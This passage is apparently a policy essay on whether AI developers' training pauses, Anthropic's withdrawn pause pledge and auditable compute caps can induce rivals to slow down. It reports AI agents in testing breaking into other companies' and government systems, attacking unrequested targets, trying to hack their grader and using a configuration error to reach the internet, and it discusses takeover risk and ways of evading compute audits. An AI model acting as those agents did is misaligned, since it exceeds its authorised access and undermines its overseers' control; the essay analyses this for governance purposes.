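Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a "living document". Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn. Hubinger said he had claimed that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would stay where they were. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that developers know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be, and he called this poor judgement. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but questioned whether it had hurt the prospects for regulation.

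The original text partly supports both sides. It plainly allowed the board to make changes, but Anthropic printed the pledge in bold near the front and told the British government it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". The only substantial loosening Anthropic foresaw was for an emergency far more extreme than the competition it cited in 2026. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, fault the company for letting people believe that the pledge was binding.

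The amendment clause gave competitors good reason to discount the pledge. The people who relied on the pledge seem to have been mostly safety researchers and prospective employees, whose trust could not make a competitor slow down.

### A pledge the board could repeal

Schelling's house buyer would forfeit money if he broke his word. Anthropic made its pledge to the public, and the only penalty for breaking it was public anger. That penalty was real, as thezvi observes, but in 2026 Anthropic evidently thought keeping the pledge would hurt it more.

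Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly by giving the Trust a veto over amendments, or by requiring a year's notice before any loosening took effect. The notice period would have made the pledge irrevocable for a year at a time, which may be long enough to matter in a fast race. A contract with a large penalty for training without the required safeguards would have come closer to the buyer's bet.

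But making the pledge irrevocable would not have given rivals a reason to slow down. It would have assured them that Anthropic would stop in certain circumstances, and if Kaplan was right about competitors, they would have kept going. The pledge also lacked what compellence requires, because Anthropic did not name a rival, set a deadline or threaten to resume if others failed to match it. Anthropic asked other developers to write similar policies, and many did, because doing so required little of them.

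Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge during its 29 months, so rivals never had to decide how to respond to one. Their frameworks are evidence of how companies react to a published policy, but offer little evidence of how those companies would have reacted if Anthropic had stopped training.

The withdrawal should make rivals more sceptical of similar pledges, in which a company promises a later sacrifice, decides for itself when it is due and can change the terms. Google had already withdrawn its promise on weapons. Anthropic's withdrawal gives less reason to doubt a developer that acts at once or gives up the means to race. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two days after it withdrew the pledge, and thezvi takes more hope from a company that takes a stand now than from one that promises to do so later.

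Anthropic limited the damage to its credibility by announcing the change openly before its commitment required a pause. If it had waited until then, competitors would have had more reason to suspect that it would drop any remaining promise as soon as keeping it became difficult. Even so, a rival thinking of stopping first now has less reason to expect Anthropic to follow, because Anthropic has stated in writing that it may continue developing if even one other developer does.

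The withdrawal also changes what a rival can infer from a pause by Anthropic. Under the old policy, a pause might have meant only that the company was obeying its own rules. If Anthropic now pauses to its own disadvantage when no rule requires it, that is better evidence that its leaders are worried, but it gives a rival less assurance about how long the pause will last.

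## The training pauses and delays of autumn 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of its training, so rivals could respond to actual restraint rather than a written policy. Neither company made its restraint depend on what a competitor did.

### Two summer halts

In July the public learned that AI models OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI then halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, while *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates it to August.

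*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributed the company's caution to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for a halt at that level, so the company may partly have been following its own rule.

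Anthropic's halt became public about two weeks later. Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during hacking tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests. It also kept those models out of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, to allow time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they could return only once their teams had met set security criteria.

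By the time Anthropic announced this, most of the training had resumed. It had previously argued that its models' growing abilities did not immediately require a pause, as long as it followed its safeguards. A competitor that relied on Anthropic's public statements in August could easily have thought Anthropic was training as usual.

Anthropic probably wasn't copying OpenAI. Its halt lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 1 September, so it must have started around early August, before OpenAI's statement of 18 August. Some people in the industry instead credited the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. But each company also had its own break-in to explain, which would have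 been reason enough to stop.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei proposed something closer to that on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him because the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

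Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm this, not that they should halt. He wanted developers in democracies to agree on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help because some kinds of coordination could raise legal problems. He also wanted governments to seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

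Anthropic immediately committed to only one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who answer to the government, these evaluators were invited by Anthropic, which could presumably ask them to leave.

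*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the times of the responses to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

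None of these endorsements obliged anyone to train more slowly. The costliest decision in that day's news was that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. But he gave that interview on the Friday, before the essay came out, so he was not responding to its publication.

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with AI safety.

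Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Sacks was asking for a costly signal, because a company that only wanted rules to burden its competitors would be unlikely to give up its own progress first. But he also argued that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up, so a company that took up his dare would have proved its sincerity to him by doing something he thought harmful.

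### OpenAI stops again

Less than two weeks later, on Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. Within hours it said that it had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI advanced. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet.

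On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Trump had just said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

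OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had announced the halt four weeks earlier. OpenAI had made resumption depend on its own safeguards, so competitors could not have changed the length of the halt by joining it or refusing to.

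### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, 11 weeks after Sacks's dare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

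Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a full six-week stop would use up half the lead. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the delay.

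The company had also been moving unusually fast. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company could stop completely for six weeks and still make more progress in a year than it had made the year before.

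Anthropic announced other measures the same day. It was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had limited internal use of one advanced model until it could test the model further. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported was to last until Anthropic had better filters against misuse.

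Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment, but the difference roughly indicates how much longer the company says it would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

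Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that they put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and OpenAI is not known to have announced a new delay of its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) presents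 OpenAI's essay as an echo of Amodei's concerns, but few companies could write such a proposal in a few hours. OpenAI also had another reason to choose that date, which was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

| Step | What competitors did afterwards |
|---|---|
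| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, 12 September | Altman promised that OpenAI would too; six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors |
| OpenAI decides against selling shares in 2026 | Anthropic sold shares on 19 November |
| OpenAI halts its most advanced training, 25 September | Anthropic and Meta released new models in October |
| Anthropic announces its delay, 30 November | OpenAI proposed agreed limits the same day |

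The promise about evaluators is the clearest case of one company's action changing what another said it would do. Anthropic had chosen a specific practice, and Altman adopted it by name within days. The influence may still have been modest, because OpenAI had already brought METR in to review the Hugging Face break-in.

The idea of embedded evaluators then spread through the government. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Amodei says the accord urged similar steps across the industry. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors visit a company, while embedded evaluators work inside it. Neither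 arrangement obliges a company to train more slowly, so Trump could support more checking while still refusing a slowdown.

AI developers continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 12 October, while OpenAI's training was halted, Meta's announcement *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced what the company called its most capable models. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By then OpenAI had replaced its withheld model with GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked above Google's.

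These releases are better evidence of whether the companies were willing to sell new models than of whether they slowed training. A model released in October was mostly trained before the September announcements, so its developer could have slowed the next training run and still released the model on schedule. But Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not known to have paused or delayed any training, despite Hassabis's and Musk's endorsements.

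No Chinese developer is known to have slowed down in response. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. Later that month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but they did not agree to slow development.

Anthropic may be the only company that adjusted its training schedule after a rival slowed. OpenAI's two halts totaled about six weeks, and Anthropic then accepted a delay of at least six weeks. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noticed the similarity. If Anthropic felt able to wait because OpenAI had lost time, the two companies' speeds are strategic complements, at least over short periods. But Amodei gave a different reason for the delay, and OpenAI was training again by then. Dearnaley also suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese developers because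 American companies had made their models harder to copy.

A simpler explanation is that both companies were reacting to the same events. OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's summer halt each followed incidents involving the company's own models. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. In November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. This pressure gave both companies reason to show restraint even if they ignored each other.

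Common pressure doesn't fully explain which companies stopped, because Google and Meta faced some of it too. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) describe similar break-ins, but neither Meta nor Google is known to have halted training as a result. OpenAI's incidents were more serious, and Anthropic has built its reputation on caution. A company's own record and reputation seem to be better predictors of whether it stopped than its competitors' actions.

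Anthropic's November delay is the hardest step to attribute to an incident, so it is the best test of whether restraint spreads. On 5 December, five days after the announcement, it was too early to expect a competitor to have changed its training schedule. Sacks, at least, was not persuaded, and called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

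### Would a full pause by Anthropic spread?

Some of Anthropic's critics think six weeks is far too little. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose or postpone great benefits. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. On this view, a unilateral pause would mostly remove the most careful competitor, as Kaplan had argued in February.

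In a comment below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dearnaley used rough numbers to show why stopping alone can be a bad bet. Suppose Anthropic thinks that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does.

The bet changes if others might follow. Suppose a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. If the probability that the others follow is *q*, a pause by Anthropic leads to a good outcome with probability 0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*). This exceeds 80% only if *q* is above about 57%. Even if a slowdown by everyone guaranteed a good outcome, *q* would have to be above 50%.

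| Chance of a good outcome if Anthropic races | If others race without it | If everyone slows | Lowest *q* that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% | 25% |

The last row shows how much the decision depends on how much safer Anthropic thinks its AI would be than its competitors'. If the difference is slight, Anthropic loses little by dropping out, so doing so can be worthwhile even with a much smaller chance that they will follow. Another LessWrong commenter guessed that Amodei thinks disaster is very unlikely, perhaps less than 1%, if his own company reaches superintelligence first. Someone with that belief would not pause even if he were certain that everyone would follow, unless he thought a slowdown would be safer still.

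In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic leads others to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices woefully inadequate, so he does not think the tradeoff is a good one. If he is right that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, a pause by Anthropic would give its rivals somewhat less reason to hurry.

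Both sides can draw on Amodei's account of how companies influence each other. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason to give up the lead. But rivals can adopt most safety practices and keep racing, whereas to match a pause they would have to give up the advantage it offered them. Chinese developers, who probably compete less for the same recruits, would feel little of the pressure Amodei describes.

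OpenAI's autumn halt is the closest there has been to a test of whether one developer's pause leads others to pause. OpenAI publicly stopped training its most advanced models for about four weeks, and none of its competitors is known to have joined it. This is only weak evidence against the hope that a pause would spread. Competitors knew that OpenAI had stopped because its own security had failed, so they could treat the halt as OpenAI's problem. A pause by a company with no recent failure would be better evidence that the danger was shared, as Williams and Freund suggested when they regretted the loss of Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment. A longer pause would also give rivals more time both to respond and to pull ahead.

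### What could be undone, and what could be checked

Soon after Amodei announced the delay, a LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if it was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Reagan's officials had raised a similar suspicion about Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

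| Step | How easily the company could reverse it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Halts in reinforcement learning | Both companies resumed most of it within weeks | Staff and any evaluators inside |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | It could release the model at any time | Anyone could see that it was not on sale; only insiders could see internal use |
| OpenAI stays private | The decision covers only 2026 | Anyone |
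| Anthropic admits evaluators | It could end their access, but they would know | The evaluators |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | It could start at any time, but the lost weeks are gone | Staff and evaluators |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | It calls the wait an experiment | Staff and evaluators |
| Anthropic moves over 100 employees | It could move them back | Mainly staff |

In Fearon's terms, nearly all of these are sunk costs, and Anthropic will be as free to race in January as it was in November. The evaluators come closest to tying its hands, because Anthropic would probably suffer publicly if it expelled them or if they reported a broken promise.

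Outside evaluators can also help competitors learn sooner when a developer pauses or resumes training. Anthropic's summer halt was mostly over before competitors heard about it, and the company didn't announce its November delay until November 30. Amodei says that outside evaluators have now started work at Anthropic. If Anthropic let them announce when the next pre-training run begins, competitors would no longer have to rely on the company's word for the length of the delay.

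## A compute cap that outsiders can audit

An evaluator inside Anthropic can confirm that the company has not started its next pre-training run, but competitors would also want to know how it is using its chips in the meantime. About two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, Dean and Larsen (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, addressed this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They proposed that each developer publish how it divides its compute among different kinds of work and let an outside auditor check the figures. The developer would then cap the share it uses to make its models more capable. A company could take either step without waiting for its competitors.

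### From a log of jobs to a percentage

The developer would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, when it ran, and which chips, model, code and data it used. It would then sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. The shares in the table are hypothetical figures from Dean and Larsen.

| Category | What it covers | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
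| Serving customers | Running models for outside users | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work reused in training | Output for customers that later feeds into new models | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | Experiments, data preparation, training, and internal AI use that supports them | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | Work with little effect on capabilities, such as some safety research | 4% | 11% |
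| Idle | Spare, broken or newly installed chips | 7% | 7% |

The capped share is capability research plus the customer work reused in training, so it is 66% in the first example and 20% in the second. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. They admit they can't define the category precisely.

Developers own several generations of chips and have to convert them into a common unit, but the conversion ratio is open to dispute. Suppose a company does its capability research on 10 new chips and everything else on 90 old ones. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 20 units out of 110, or 18%. If it counts as one and a half, research takes 15 out of 105, or 14%, and the company meets a 15% cap without changing anything it does. A pre-registered cap therefore has to specify the conversion ratios.

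Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would include an estimate of its error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of the compute reported as going to such projects were really going to disguised capability research, 30 draws would miss it only about 4% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, they would miss it 55% of the time. A year of reports would almost certainly include it, but someone would still have to recognise it from the project's description.

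### A year's delay

In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI very rapidly improves itself. They call the estimate rough and think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to prepare something more durable.

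Cutting capability research from 66% of compute to 15% divides the compute it receives by 4.4. The resulting delay depends on how much work remains and how strongly progress depends on compute. If research speed is proportional to compute, 3.5 months of work would take about 15.5 months under the cap, a delay of one year. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, the cap would roughly double the time needed, so a one-year delay would require about 11 months of remaining work.

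*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that AI progress depends strongly on compute. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper concedes that the assumption is contestable, because it rules out a runaway improvement in software alone.

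A percentage cap also allows more capability research as the company's total compute grows. If that total tripled every year, the company would return to its pre-cap level of capability research after about 16 months without ever breaching the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an earlier proposal, recommends a hard cap on total research compute instead. A fixed amount would be easier for a rival to interpret, but a growing company would give up more each year by keeping to it, and so would have more reason to abandon it.

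### If one company does it alone

The one-year estimate makes sense only if all the leading developers adopt the cap. If only one does, its fastest competitor determines when the more powerful AI arrives. A company with a three-month lead could delay the arrival by roughly three months at most, and a company that is not in the lead might not delay it at all.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Capping a single leading company would also slow competitors that copy it, but by less.

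The cap would weaken a company in research but strengthen it in the market. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute for customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company could serve more than twice as many people or charge them less. Its competitors might use more of their own chips to serve customers and protect their sales, which would slow their research. Or they might put even more into research, hoping to win customers back with models the capped company could not match. The first response seems more likely while customers are short of computing power, and the second once customers care mainly about having the best model.

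Some companies would also give up less than others by adopting the cap. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift compute from research to serving users. Cynics might note, Leicht adds, that Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Rivals would learn little from such a company's cap about how dangerous it thought the race was.

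A developer worried mainly about safety could take the extra compute from its customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice with a limit on how much service customers may lose. In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers that chance by at most one more percentage point. A company that took compute only from customers might make its own work much safer, but its rivals would see no slowdown to match.

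### What auditors can and cannot see

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's job into two parts. The auditor has to confirm that the company is using the compute the auditor can see in the way it says, and that the company isn't using any other compute.

Known data centres are the easiest to check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its science advisers, considers it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. Only a few companies have enough compute to matter, and inspectors can measure a chip's speed, its memory and its connections to other chips. They can also cross-check against electricity use. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 busy chips draw 150 megawatts, so a company could hardly claim that they were switched off.

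However, a meter can't show what the chips are computing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both cases. The auditor therefore has to rely on the company's logs and test whether they are complete.

Records from chip makers and sellers help establish how many chips the company owns. An auditor can compare the chips it bought with those on its premises and ask about any that are missing. This comparison would not reveal chips that someone else bought. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would draw only 7.5 megawatts at the same rate, and could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. A company could also rent chips through a partner, or pay another firm to run experiments and hand over the results. Dean and Larsen count outside compute among the evasions that worry them most. Outside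 compute would leave no trace in the company's own logs, but payments for it might appear in the company's bank accounts, where an accountant could find them.

The other evasion they stress is relabelling. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. A developer could pose as one of these customers, and the auditor would see how much text the model processed but not what it was about. Lifland describes another route, in which someone does AI research outside the company with the developer's public model and then slips the results back in.

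An audit of compute cannot detect better research methods. If researchers find a way to learn twice as much from each experiment, a company at 15% makes the progress it would previously have made at 30%, without breaking any promise. A cap even gives researchers more reason to look for such methods.

Leicht thinks limits of this kind look fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method would not withstand a determined cheat, but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, which would still be a threefold cut. A rival could tolerate that error more easily than the chance that the whole cap was a sham.

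These methods work only if the company lets auditors in and its rivals trust those auditors. A Chinese developer might trust an American auditor no more than it trusts the American company. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) reports that the technical tools for checking what chips compute under an international agreement are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let countries switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

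### How far a clean audit moves a rival

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is keeping its cap, and will slow down only if it becomes more than 80% confident. An auditor catches 60% of breaches and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such companies, 50 keep the cap and pass the audit, while 50 break it and 20 of those pass anyway. Since 50 of the 70 companies that pass are keeping the cap, a pass raises the rival's confidence to 71%. If a second, independent auditor is equally accurate, only 8 of the 20 violators that passed the first audit also pass the second. Passing both audits raises the rival's confidence to 50 out of 58, or 86%, so the rival slows down.

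Two audits give the rival less confidence if both auditors have the same blind spot. Suppose 15 of the 50 cheats use rented chips that neither auditor can see. Each auditor catches 30 of the other 35, which is still 60% of all cheats. Almost 16 cheats pass both audits, and the rival's confidence reaches only 76%.

| Evidence | Cheats that pass, out of 50 | Rival's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50 | 50% |
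| One clean audit | 20 | 71% |
| Two clean, independent audits | 8 | 86% |
| Two clean audits with the same blind spot | 15.7 | 76% |
| Ten clean audits with the same blind spot | 15 | 77% |
| Two clean audits with the same blind spot, and a check of payments that finds 10 of the 15 renters | 5.7 | 90% |

The rival will slow down only if it is more than 80% confident that the cap is being kept, which requires that fewer than a quarter of breaches escape notice. Repeating the same check cannot bring the share that low, however many auditors do it, so adding one different kind of check helps more here than adding eight of the same kind.

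These figures apply only if cheats don't change their methods to avoid the audit. A company that knew about the blind spot would do its secret research there if it could. If all 50 cheats could do so, a clean audit would leave the rival's confidence at 50%. Some evasions can remain possible, but the ones auditors cannot see need to be expensive, slow or likely to involve someone who will disclose them.

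If the rival starts at 30% confidence instead of 50%, two clean, independent audits raise its confidence only to 73%. Google and Anthropic have both withdrawn well-known promises, which gives competitors a reason to start with low confidence.

Real auditors would also raise some false alarms, since reasonable people will disagree about what counts as capability research. If an auditor flags one honest company in ten, a flag lowers the rival's confidence that the developer is honest from 50% to 14%. An honest developer could therefore lose its rival's cooperation over a dispute about definitions, so before the first report it should agree on a way to settle such disputes.

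### Who could release the company

A clean report every two weeks would shorten the detection lag that matters so much in the race that Fudenberg and Koh model, but it would cover only the past, and the rival also needs some assurance about the coming months.

Dean and Larsen would first include the reports in the safety framework that California requires of large developers, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial filings. They think this would make the chief executive and the board check the figures carefully, though executives might still lie and staff might conspire without their knowledge. Liability would discourage false reports, but it would not stop a company from truthfully announcing that it had dropped the cap. To make the cap hard to undo, the company has to give someone else the power to lift it.

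| Method | Who could release the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A term in its charter | Its shareholders, and anyone else whose consent the charter requires | Shareholders may want it to race |
| A bond that it forfeits if it breaks the cap | Whoever would receive the money | It may prefer to pay |
| Long contracts that sell its compute | The customers, for a price | It can buy or rent other chips |
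| Limits built into the chips | Whoever controls the unlocking codes | Existing chips may lack suitable limits |
| A law | The legislature, or a regulator with power to grant exemptions | It depends on the government |

A charter term would stop the board from dropping the cap on its own, as Anthropic's board dropped its pledge. Someone with the right to sue would still have to be willing to enforce the term.

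The bond is the closest of these to the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. Suppose breaking the cap would bring a company $10 billion, whether or not anyone found out. If auditors catch 60% of breaches, the bond must exceed about $17 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. A company that expected a decisive lead in AI to be worth far more would break the cap anyway and forfeit the bond if caught. The choice of recipient affects how easily the company could get out of the bond. Like the third party to the buyer's bet, a charity that receives money only after a breach has little to lose by cancelling the bond for a modest fee. A rival developer would demand more because it benefits from the cap, but it would also have an incentive to dispute every clean audit.

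For a company acting alone, selling the compute looks most practical. Developers already sell computing services, and courts routinely enforce commercial contracts. If customers held rights to 80% of a company's chips for two years, the company would have to buy those rights back to use the chips for research. The price would probably rise in a race, when everyone wanted more chips. The contracts would have to exclude other frontier developers, or the company would be supplying compute for its rivals' research.

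A chip with built-in limits could, for example, stop working unless it regularly received a new code, or limit how many other chips it connects to, which would prevent large training runs. Such limits would suit a complete pause better than a 15% cap, because a chip cannot easily distinguish safety experiments from capabilities experiments. Whoever held the codes would also gain great power over the company, and might use it for other purposes.

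A law is the hardest kind of cap for the company to escape, and it could also bind competitors in the same country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest requiring developers to spend, for example, at least 70% of compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving no more than 5% for anything else. Developers would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share. Because competitors could read that work, a company would gain little by counting capability research as safety research, and auditors would have fewer arguments about which is which. Under such a law, a developer would no longer need to persuade domestic rivals by example, but foreign rivals could still race.

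### Caps that depend on something else

Lifland gives the example of an unconditional cap that holds research to 10% of compute while AI is rapidly improving itself. Such a cap would reassure rivals but leave them free to race.

Other proposals make a slowdown depend on danger. IFP, an American think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources from those activities to other uses, such as serving customers. Companies would therefore not have to slow down before they need to. But two companies following the same rule can be on different sides of the threshold, so one may slow down while the other continues.

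*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme to address that problem. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. Everyone resumes only after researchers have analysed the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

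Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

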